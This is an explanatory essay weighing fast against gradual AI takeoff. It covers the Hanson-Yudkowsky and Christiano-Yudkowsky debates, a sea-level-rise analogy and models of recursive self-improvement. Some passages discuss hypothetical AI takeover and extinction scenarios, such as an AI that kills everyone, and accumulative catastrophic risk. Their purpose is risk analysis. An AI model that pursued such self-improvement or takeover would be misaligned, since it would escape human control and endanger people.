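# Is the singularity near and sudden, or slow like the rise of the sea?

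## What the singularity is, and the difference between soon and sudden

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which greater-than-human intelligence advances technology so fast that people can neither foresee nor follow the changes. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop working. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human affairs in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computing, about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted the word in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

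Some people who believe in the singularity expect it to begin within a few years, and some expect it to take only an afternoon once it starts. A person can hold either belief without the other, but arguments about the singularity often confuse the two.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid rise in machine ability that comes from AI systems building better AI systems. The process in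 which AI does some or all of the work of making its successor is called recursive self-improvement. Good declined to guess how the later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke this argument into steps that critics can challenge one at a time. He writes that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, and soon after, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. All of this holds only if no "defeater", such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents it.

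The argument depends mostly on the step to superintelligence, which Good's reasoning supports less well than it seems to. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, its successor adds 5%, the next adds 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original designers. An explosion needs gains that shrink more slowly than this, or don't shrink at all. Whether AI research would produce such gains is an empirical question that definitions can't settle.

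Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and credits the argument for the latter to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and then computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This explains why the mathematical term "singularity" seemed apt, although physics would stop the process well short of infinity. Faster machines need not be more intelligent, so either explosion could happen without the other.

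Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, focused more on what people can know about the future. He wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future" because their stories now had to include minds superior to their own. He compared the change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. This version of the singularity requires superhuman minds, without which Vinge thought there would only be a glut of technical riches. Those minds would not have to come from artificial intelligence. They could also come from computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people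 and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it to result from exponential trends already under way, without a sudden break or a single decisive machine. He holds that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He illustrates this with a lake owner whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner leaves on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, with no change in the doubling rate, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. Kurzweil says explicitly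 that growth stays finite throughout and looks like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took part in both of the debates below, sorted these versions into schools. In his view, their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict (Yudkowsky, 2007). A forecaster who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099 contradicts Vinge's view that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds, and also Good's view that the curve should bend sharply upward once machines do the research. So evidence for one school can count against another. Decades of steady improvement in chips support Kurzweil's method but are little evidence of whether machines doing the research would speed up progress as sharply as Good expected.

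Mind uploading is a second possible route to the singularity. It means copying a brain in enough detail that a computer can run the same mind. Chalmers uses it to argue that human-level AI is possible. If the brain is a machine and people learn to emulate it, he reasons, the emulation will behave as intelligently as the original. A faithful copy would be no cleverer than the person it came from, but it could run as fast as the hardware allowed, and its owners could make a thousand more. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that speed alone was the interesting case. He suggested that a dog's mind running for a thousand dog-years might never arrive at one human insight.

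### When it starts, how long it takes, and whether it jumps

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI, or mind uploading, will arrive. *Takeoff speed* is how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes takeoff as the change in the pace of progress as AI does a larger share of the work of creating the next AI. A coding assistant does perhaps 1% of that work, later systems do 5% and then 50%, and a system that can do everything people do would do 100%. A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the previous trend.

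How soon the singularity arrives and how suddenly it happens are separate questions. Someone may think that human-level AI is eighty years away and that superintelligence will follow within a week, while someone else may think the process has already begun and will take another thirty years. Change can also be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains this using the history of the world economy. On a chart covering ten thousand years, the industrial revolution looks like an abrupt break, yet a single accelerating curve fits the whole record tolerably well. The post classes such growth as continuous and fast, and uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would show up as a step in what AI can do or in how quickly AI improves. Guns are an example of continuous progress, since early ones were worse than crossbows in some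 respects and improved gradually, whereas a nuclear chain reaction is discontinuous because it either sustains itself or does not.

The date and the speed affect each other. If weaker AI systems already speed up research, human-level AI arrives earlier than it would without their help, assuming the problem is equally hard in both cases. This is why the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a smooth takeoff, claims that "slow" takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky calls this disingenuous. In the exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objects that the date of superintelligence is itself in dispute, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually place the big effects further from today. The date also affects the speed, because a very early date leaves little time for a gradual transformation. When Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's forecast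 would change if the upheaval came in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano answered that some of the assumptions behind it would then have failed.

### How slow is slow?

Two measures of takeoff speed recur in the literature. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year.

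A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. World output now grows at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. So in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the economy grows about six times as fast as it does now for years before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examines estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It finds one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable earlier one around the beginnings of farming. The records for those millennia are thin, but a fast takeoff by this test would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

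World output is a crude measure, though. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that forecasters overrate it for both purposes, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a specific reason: AI may grow steadily for a long time while it is still too small a part of the economy to move the total. In an invented example, AI starts at 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. From a starting total of 100, output rises to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. It doubles within the fourth year, without having doubled over any four-year stretch before that, so Christiano's test classifies this smooth growth as "fast". The test is a reasonable check on whether people get warning from the economy, but it does not detect discontinuities in the technology.

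"Slow" also means different things on the two measures, which often confuses new readers. Christiano expects AI that could lift growth to about 50% a year to come before AI that could lift it to 100%, with a gap of "years rather than months or decades" between them. On Bostrom's scale that is a moderate takeoff. People who argue for a slow takeoff usually mean something like Christiano's version, and some of them now prefer to call it "continuous". Even this is much faster than the rise of the sea. In the four years that the slow case allows for world output to double, the sea would rise by a couple of centimetres at its present rate of a few millimetres a year.

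The table below places one person in each combination of date and duration. "Near" means within about thirty years of the time of writing. "Sudden" means taking less than ten years, and "gradual" means taking longer.

| | Sudden (under ten years) | Gradual (ten years or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vinge: superhuman minds by 2030, then a new era within days or months | Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2030, near-vertical growth before mid-century |
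| Far | Chalmers: no human-level AI for three decades, then superintelligence perhaps within years | Robin Hanson: change over decades or centuries |

The placement of Hanson, an economist, is less certain than the others, because he argued much more about pace than about dates. Christiano is not in the table because his test contains no date. Judged by duration, he would belong in the left-hand column, under "sudden", with the people he has argued against for years. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much warning the world will get and whether progress will jump.

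### The two debates

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that privately uses its own tools to improve those tools until it can dominate most industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use such tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore expected any great change to be preceded by a long period in which many groups improve their products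 and pick up one another's ideas, with nobody far in front. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises that period as decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local jump, taking weeks or hours according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He argued that a system that rewrites its own way of thinking should either stop improving or improve faster and faster, since steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Engelbart's tools had never improved their users' thinking to anything like that degree. On this view, the world looks fairly ordinary until one project leaves all the others behind.

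Christiano took over the gradualist side, and on September 14, 2021 he and Yudkowsky met in an online chat to find out where they differed. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened. Investment would reach the trillions, with a company like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. At some point AI would double the pace of the entire field, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after three. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on its usual track until the day an AI killed everyone. He argued that regulators would delay the profitable uses, so a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car years before anyone approved it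 for sale, and the world could end in the meantime. The fatal system might also be an odd prototype outside the projects that received most of the investment. He conceded that 10% growth plainly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

The disagreement about growth rates rests on a disagreement about how much an AI just short of a world-changing one could do. Christiano thinks it would still change the world a good deal, and that somebody would build it first because it would be profitable. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet, so a small addition to a design can evidently produce a very large gain in ability. Christiano responds that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and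 would not leave such a gain unexploited. This is a good reply, and Alexander was persuaded that the analogy should not carry much weight. But it does not address Yudkowsky's other example, the chain reaction, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to entirely different outcomes.

Christiano's forecast is also easier to prove wrong than Yudkowsky's. If AI becomes superhuman while the economy is still growing at 3% a year, Christiano is clearly wrong. Both men would expect ordinary growth for a while, and Yudkowsky's forecast differs from the rest only near the end. Christiano complained during the chat that a person who wants credit for being right has to say in advance what he expects. He has a fair point about credit, though a claim that is hard to test early may still be true. By Alexander's account, Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

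## Whether the rise of the sea is a good comparison

Some people who expect a gradual singularity compare it to the rise of the sea. Written out in steps, the comparison is an argument:

1. The singularity is real but slow, like the rise of the sea.
2. Slow changes leave people time to adapt.
3. So the singularity needs no urgent response.

Several writers have made similar points. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likens climate change to a "soft", or gradual, takeoff, because temperatures rise by a few degrees over a century. He writes that a "hard" takeoff would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week. The technology writer Mark Pesce, in *peri singular*, points out that extinctions that look instantaneous in the geological record took tens of thousands of years or more, and he sees no reason why the singularity should be different. Pesce is surely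 right that the singularity would take people some time to live through, but geology gives no clue whether that would be an afternoon or a century.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI risk, records the argument that an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible" because AI progress is narrow and gradual. Gradual progress is some reason to think that a catastrophe is not imminent, but little reason to think that it is not credible, since a slowly rising sea can still flood a city.

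### Moravec's flood

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier used the image of rising water to make a different point. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he described a landscape in which height stands for human competence. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, because people are strongest at what has long mattered for survival. The water level stands for the performance of computers. The water had already covered the lowlands, putting human calculators and record clerks out of work, and was reaching the foothills when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec thought that at that rate the peaks would be under water within another half-century.

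He based the forecast on hardware. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching a whole person would take 100 million MIPS, and he expected home computers to have that much before 2030. The computing power available to AI programs had doubled every year since 1990, or about a thousandfold in a decade, so the flood he described is fast. The image describes the order in which machines overtake people at different skills, but only roughly. By 2023 chatbots could converse on almost any subject, while robots still struggled to fold laundry.

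The physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* (passage reprinted in *AI: The Great Flood*, by the AI consultant Alan Thompson, 2023). In his version, the water rises "like global warming on steroids" towards a critical level, at which machines become able to design AI. People raise the water to that level by improving machines, after which machines improve machines and may rapidly submerge the remaining land. A more recent study of work tasks also uses the image, as "rising tides". So gradualists are not the only ones who compare AI to a rising sea, and in Tegmark's version the rise could lead to a sudden takeoff.

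### How fast the sea rises

The sea rises mainly because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into it. Floating ice adds almost nothing when it melts, because it already displaces its own weight in water. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate body, attributes 50% of the rise between 1971 and 2018 to warming water, 22% to glaciers, 20% to ice sheets and 8% to changes in the water stored on land (quoted in Corrales Comment, a local newspaper, 2021). But from 2006 to 2018 land ice contributed the most, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lost mass four times as fast in 2010–2019 as in 1992–1999.

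The rates in the table come from IPCC Working Group 1's 2021 assessment and from the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026).

| Period | Average rise per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–1971 | 1.3 mm | IPCC Working Group 1 |
| 1971–2006 | 1.9 mm | IPCC Working Group 1 |
| 2006–2018 | 3.7 mm | IPCC Working Group 1 |
| 1993–2011 | 2.65 mm | WMO |
| 2012–2025 | 4.75 mm | WMO |

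The earliest figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 mm a year. The sea has risen about 20 cm since 1901, which RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, calls unprecedented in at least 3,000 years. It has risen about 11 cm since satellite measurements began in 1993, according to IPS News.

The satellite record also shows a clear acceleration. The rate of rise grew by 80% between the two WMO periods, whose midpoints are about 17 years apart, so it doubles roughly every twenty years. WMO's *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* gives rates for different periods, 2.1 mm a year in 1993–2002 and 4.1 mm in 2016–2025, which imply a doubling about every 24 years. A single year is weak evidence of the trend. For example, natural variability limited the rise in 2025, according to WMO's *State of the Climate 2025* (2026), although the ocean kept warming and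 the glaciers kept shrinking.

For 2050, the IPCC projects a likely rise of 15–23 cm above the 1995–2014 average if emissions are very low, and 20–29 cm if they are very high. The ranges overlap because the sea takes decades to respond to warmer air, so much of the rise to 2050 will come from warming that has already happened. By 2100 the ranges no longer overlap, at 28–55 cm for very low emissions and roughly 60–100 cm for very high emissions. These ranges leave out the worst possibilities because they include only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence, according to the European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level*. A team from Singapore and the Netherlands used a different method and found a 90% chance of a rise between 0.5 and 1.9 metres under high emissions, the Philippine Morning Post (2025) reported.

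The sea will keep rising for centuries after 2100, according to IPCC projections summarised by Modern Power Systems. Cutting emissions would change how far and how fast it rises, but cannot quickly cool an ocean that has already warmed.

### Where the rise is not gentle

A rate of a few millimetres a year is an average over the whole ocean and over recent decades, but ice sheets can behave differently. The American Institute of Physics traces the worry to John Hollin, who argued in 1962 that the edges of the Antarctic ice, where it rests on the sea floor, hold back the enormous mass behind them. A rise in the sea could float those edges off the floor and let the ice flow faster into the water. Floating ice shelves also slow the flow, and a weakened shelf can break up catastrophically. Skeptical Science, a climate-science website, compares an ice sheet to a fully loaded freight train, which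 is hard to set moving and just as hard to stop. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by 5 or 6 metres.

The sea has risen much faster in the past. Around 14,500 years ago, as the last ice age ended, it rose by about 20 metres in roughly 500 years. The scientific account reproduced in *Sea Level Rise* gives a rate of 40 mm a year or more, which is over eight times the present rate. Over a seventy-year life, a person would have seen the water rise by nearly three metres. *Trigger for past rapid sea level rise discovered* (Hartz, 2012) describes how researchers at the University of Bristol traced this rise, and another rapid one 8,200 years ago, to "saddle-collapse". A saddle is a low ridge of ice between two higher domes. As it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster.

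Even a steady rise can do sudden damage, because coasts flood when the water tops a wall. Suppose that at some harbour, floods become ten times rarer with every extra 25 cm of water height. If the sea tops the harbour wall once a century today, it will do so once a decade after average sea level rises by 25 cm, and once a year after 50 cm. Real coasts vary, but doc.surf's *Sea level rise*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, gives increases in flood hazard of 10 to 1,000 times for even modest rises. The IPCC's range for 2050 under very high emissions includes 25 cm.

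However, John Englander, in *Worst Case, How Fast Could Sea Level Rise?*, finds no mechanism that could raise the sea suddenly within a day, and puts the maximum rise at around 30 cm in a year. This is one author's rough figure, and a rise that large in a single year would be a disaster, but the estimate rules out anything as sudden as an intelligence explosion over a weekend.

### How AI differs from the sea

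The rate at which the sea rises doubles every twenty to twenty-five years, about as often as world output does. If AI changed the world no faster than that, its effects would be hard to tell from ordinary economic growth. Few people would call that a singularity, so taking the comparison literally is closer to denying the singularity than to calling it slow. Some measured AI abilities double much faster, within months.

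But acceleration alone is a poor basis for a forecast. If the rate of sea level rise kept doubling every twenty years, the sea would be about two metres higher by 2100, twice the top of the IPCC's likely range for very high emissions. Climate scientists can check an extrapolation like this against the physics of ice and water. They can also measure the cause of the rise, since they know the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to a fraction of a part per million. AI researchers can count chips and score tests, but they have no agreed unit of intelligence and no established law relating computing power to its effects on the world. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests that this is one reason people perceive the risks of AI and climate change differently.

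To mock the idea that present harms from AI make future ones less worrying, Scott Alexander imagined someone who dismisses future famines because climate change is already causing wildfires. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader named Eugene Norman objects that later climate change is just more of what is happening now, whereas narrow AI, which does one kind of task, need not lead to superintelligence. He is right that the link is less certain for AI, but the uncertainty doesn't favour slowness, because a poorly understood process may stall or may go much faster than anyone expects.

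The sea also has far more inertia than AI. If emissions stopped tomorrow, the sea would keep rising, while a company that stopped training AI would have the same models next year as it has now. Investment and rivalry drive AI progress, and people could in principle change both. The sea also takes decades to respond fully to a warmer atmosphere, but a company can copy a finished model onto thousands of machines within hours.

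Sea-level rise and AI progress both have thresholds. For an ice sheet, one lies where the ice lifts off the sea floor. For AI, Tegmark puts one at the point where machines can design AI, while more ordinary thresholds resemble the harbour wall. If a job has twenty steps and any mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A smooth improvement in reliability can therefore make a useless system useful rather abruptly.

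The largest difference is how much each process can speed itself up. The sinking saddle of ice sped up its own melting, but melting ends when the ice runs out, and all the ice on land would raise the sea by about 65 metres. AI might contribute to its own growth much more directly. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* in May 2026 that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he is well placed to know and also has an interest in being believed. Even if he is right, the gains might shrink from one successor to the next. Researchers use mathematical models of self-improving AI to study whether they would, and the physics of the sea doesn't help answer that question.

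### What "soon" should mean

Even if the singularity turns out to be slow, the argument still needs its second premise, that slow changes leave time to adapt, and "slow" is too vague to support it. Hanson proposes a better test in *When Is “Soon”?*, where he recommends calling something "soon" only when its timescale is short compared with some other timescale that matters. If a doctor says that cancer will kill a patient soon, the patient cares whether it will do so before researchers find a cure, or before he has raised his children. He might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster if he could raise his children, and researchers could find a cure, a hundred times faster.

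Whether the sea's rise counts as slow depends on how long people need to build defences. At the present rate, the sea would rise about 10 cm during the twenty years it might take to plan and build a wall, which is manageable if the builders allow for it. For AI, the defences include safety research, laws and agreements between countries. If some AI ability doubled every six months, a law that took three years to pass would come into force when systems were 64 times as capable by that measure. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the challenges could arrive on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for. This mismatch could arise without a sudden takeoff. Yampolskiy adds that even if superintelligence is centuries away, making it safe might take longer.

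Hanson uses the test to defend a calmer view. He imagines future civilization speeding up until 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000 did. The result would bewilder people today, but each generation would deal mainly with the next one, which would have roughly similar power. He argues that ancestors and descendants have always managed their conflicts on those terms and could continue to do so at a faster pace. This is a better defence of gradual change than the comparison with the sea, because it explains why gradualness would help. But it depends on neighbouring generations staying close in power, and would fail if one generation of AI were far ahead of the people and machines that came before it.

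Slow change can also be dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), contrasts two ways AI might cause human extinction or permanent collapse. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a very powerful AI does it in one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. Kasirzadeh explains how a gradual process could end in catastrophe, but not where the critical thresholds lie or how likely that outcome is. The forum post *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* raises a related fear, though its author claims only moderate confidence.

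### When climate sets the deadline

The science-fiction novelist Karl Schroeder reverses the comparison in *No time for the singularity*, an essay shared by Boing Boing (2008), by treating climate change as the urgent problem and the singularity as something that would come too late to help. He grants for the sake of argument that computers will surpass people within about 25 years and then rapidly become godlike. But he argues that if people don't solve the climate problem within the next decade, even godlike machines won't be able to help, because no amount of thinking can undo irreversible damage. He advises his fellow writers to forget the singularity.

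Schroeder's ten-year deadline passed in 2018. The seas have begun a rise that will last centuries, which supports part of his point. But his deadline treats the problem as all-or-nothing, when it is a matter of degree. Very low emissions would still roughly halve the rise expected by 2100 compared with very high emissions, so late help is worth having. His order of events is also open to dispute, since *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* raises the possibility that human-level AI will arrive before the severe effects of climate change.

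Another argument from 2008 for putting climate change first depends only on when the singularity will arrive. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, and gave this as one of his reasons for working on other things. Neither writer needed the singularity to be gradual, and Schroeder was happy to assume that it would be sudden. People can reasonably leave a problem for later if it is far enough away, however fast it will eventually move, but a slow pace doesn't by itself justify waiting when the problem is close.

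### How coastal planners prepare

People plan for sea-level rise even though it is slow. *What drives uncertainties in adapting to sea-level rise?* (Sally Brown, 2016) describes the difficulties planners face. They don't know whether to plan for a rise of 1 metre by 2100 or 1.4 metres. They also have to allow for the movement of the land. In parts of Bangladesh the ground commonly sinks by 10 mm a year, twice as fast as the sea is rising. One cause of the sinking is that people pump water from beneath the ground. Population and wealth along the coast are also hard to predict, and some places cannot afford to adapt at all.

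Her answer is to build in stages and watch the sea closely. Planners can put up sea walls, add sand to beaches, raise buildings or retreat inland. It may make little sense to build today for the sea level of 2116 if the structure will last only forty years. A flexible scheme allows for later additions. For example, planners can give a wall foundations broad enough to support a taller one, then use measurements of the sea to decide when to raise it.

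How seriously to take an unlikely high rise in sea level depends on what the sea wall protects. Brown told a reader that the acceptable risk is different for a nuclear power station and a community centre. The Singapore study gives a 90% chance that the sea will rise by 0.5 to 1.9 metres, which leaves perhaps a 5% chance that it will rise further. The builders of a community centre might accept a 5% chance of flooding by the end of the century, but the builders of a power station could not. By the standards of coastal planning, even Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is a main scenario. Anyone who thinks a fast takeoff would threaten everyone's life has a strong reason to prepare for it, even if they expect a slow one.

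Preparation also has downsides, and Hanson thinks people can overdo it. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that technology has mostly advanced gradually and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent more of them. He thinks excessive precaution arguably killed nuclear power. But Tegmark argues in the book that although people learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, this method fails once a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits.

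Coastal planners can safely wait and watch because they have good gauges and because even the worst collapse of the ice would take years to raise the sea by a metre. Hanson's approach would be much safer if AI researchers could find a similar limit on how fast AI can advance. They would also need a gauge that showed trouble early enough for people to act, and the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is largely about whether the economy would provide one.

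## What mathematical models say about AI that improves AI

Most mathematical models of self-improving AI are versions of one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly AI's current capability affects its further growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and A grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that each doubling takes less time than the last and, in the formula, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

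Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when r is 1.

| r | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 20 | Never |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1,024 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 135,000 | After 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | – | After 2.9 years |

After the first year, the four cases are still so close together that a noisy measure of AI capability could easily fail to tell them apart, even though capability in one of them reaches infinity less than two years later.

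The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he is not sure anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until they run short of food, and hyperbolic growth could likewise describe AI well until it runs into limits on chips, data or intelligence itself. Growth must therefore stop following the formula before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Ord adds that a few measures could reach infinity harmlessly. For example, the average time between a system's errors becomes infinite once it stops making errors at one kind of task, even if it is still poor at others.

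### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

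AI changes this result if it can do the researchers' work. Let A measure how efficiently AI turns computing power into research, and let C be the computing power available. The research workforce is then C·A, and putting that in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 62% faster. The same doubling uses up easy ideas, which by itself would cut the growth rate by 29%. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15% with every doubling.

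The derivation covers growth only in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI workers could also do research on making themselves more intelligent. But counting workers can also overstate what AI could do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out an implausible implication of such models: enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

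### How strong the returns to research are

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the balance between λ and β with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, two AIs take three months over the first of these and four AIs take four and a half months over the second, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, later doublings come faster still, and the formula reaches infinity eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the research needed for each doubling is more than twice that needed for the last.

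Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β instead of r. The two numbers differ (in the example above, r was 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4), but both pass 1 when λ equals β. The ratio is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles, so researchers can estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson judged that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, probably faster than research effort was growing, and concluded that the ratio is likely above 1.

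Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimated the ratio for several kinds of AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Tadepalli instead compared growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, with growth in the work AI does per unit of computing power, about 2.5-fold a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Central λ/β | Range | Source |
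|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Earlier study listed by Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The ranges also don't account for flaws in the data. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of today's language models that drew heavily on work in computer vision. When they measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by papers, their figures gave a ratio of about 0.96. Some past software progress may also have depended on the chips that companies were rapidly buying at the time,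 in which case the true ratio for software alone is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the ratio.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what such numbers would mean once AI does all AI research. It averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that the returns stay at the estimated level and that nothing else slows progress.

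The assumed λ is questionable, though. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. Ho and Whitfill admit that this is unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than λ and β themselves. But the ratio can only show whether progress accelerates, not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large, the ratio would be unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

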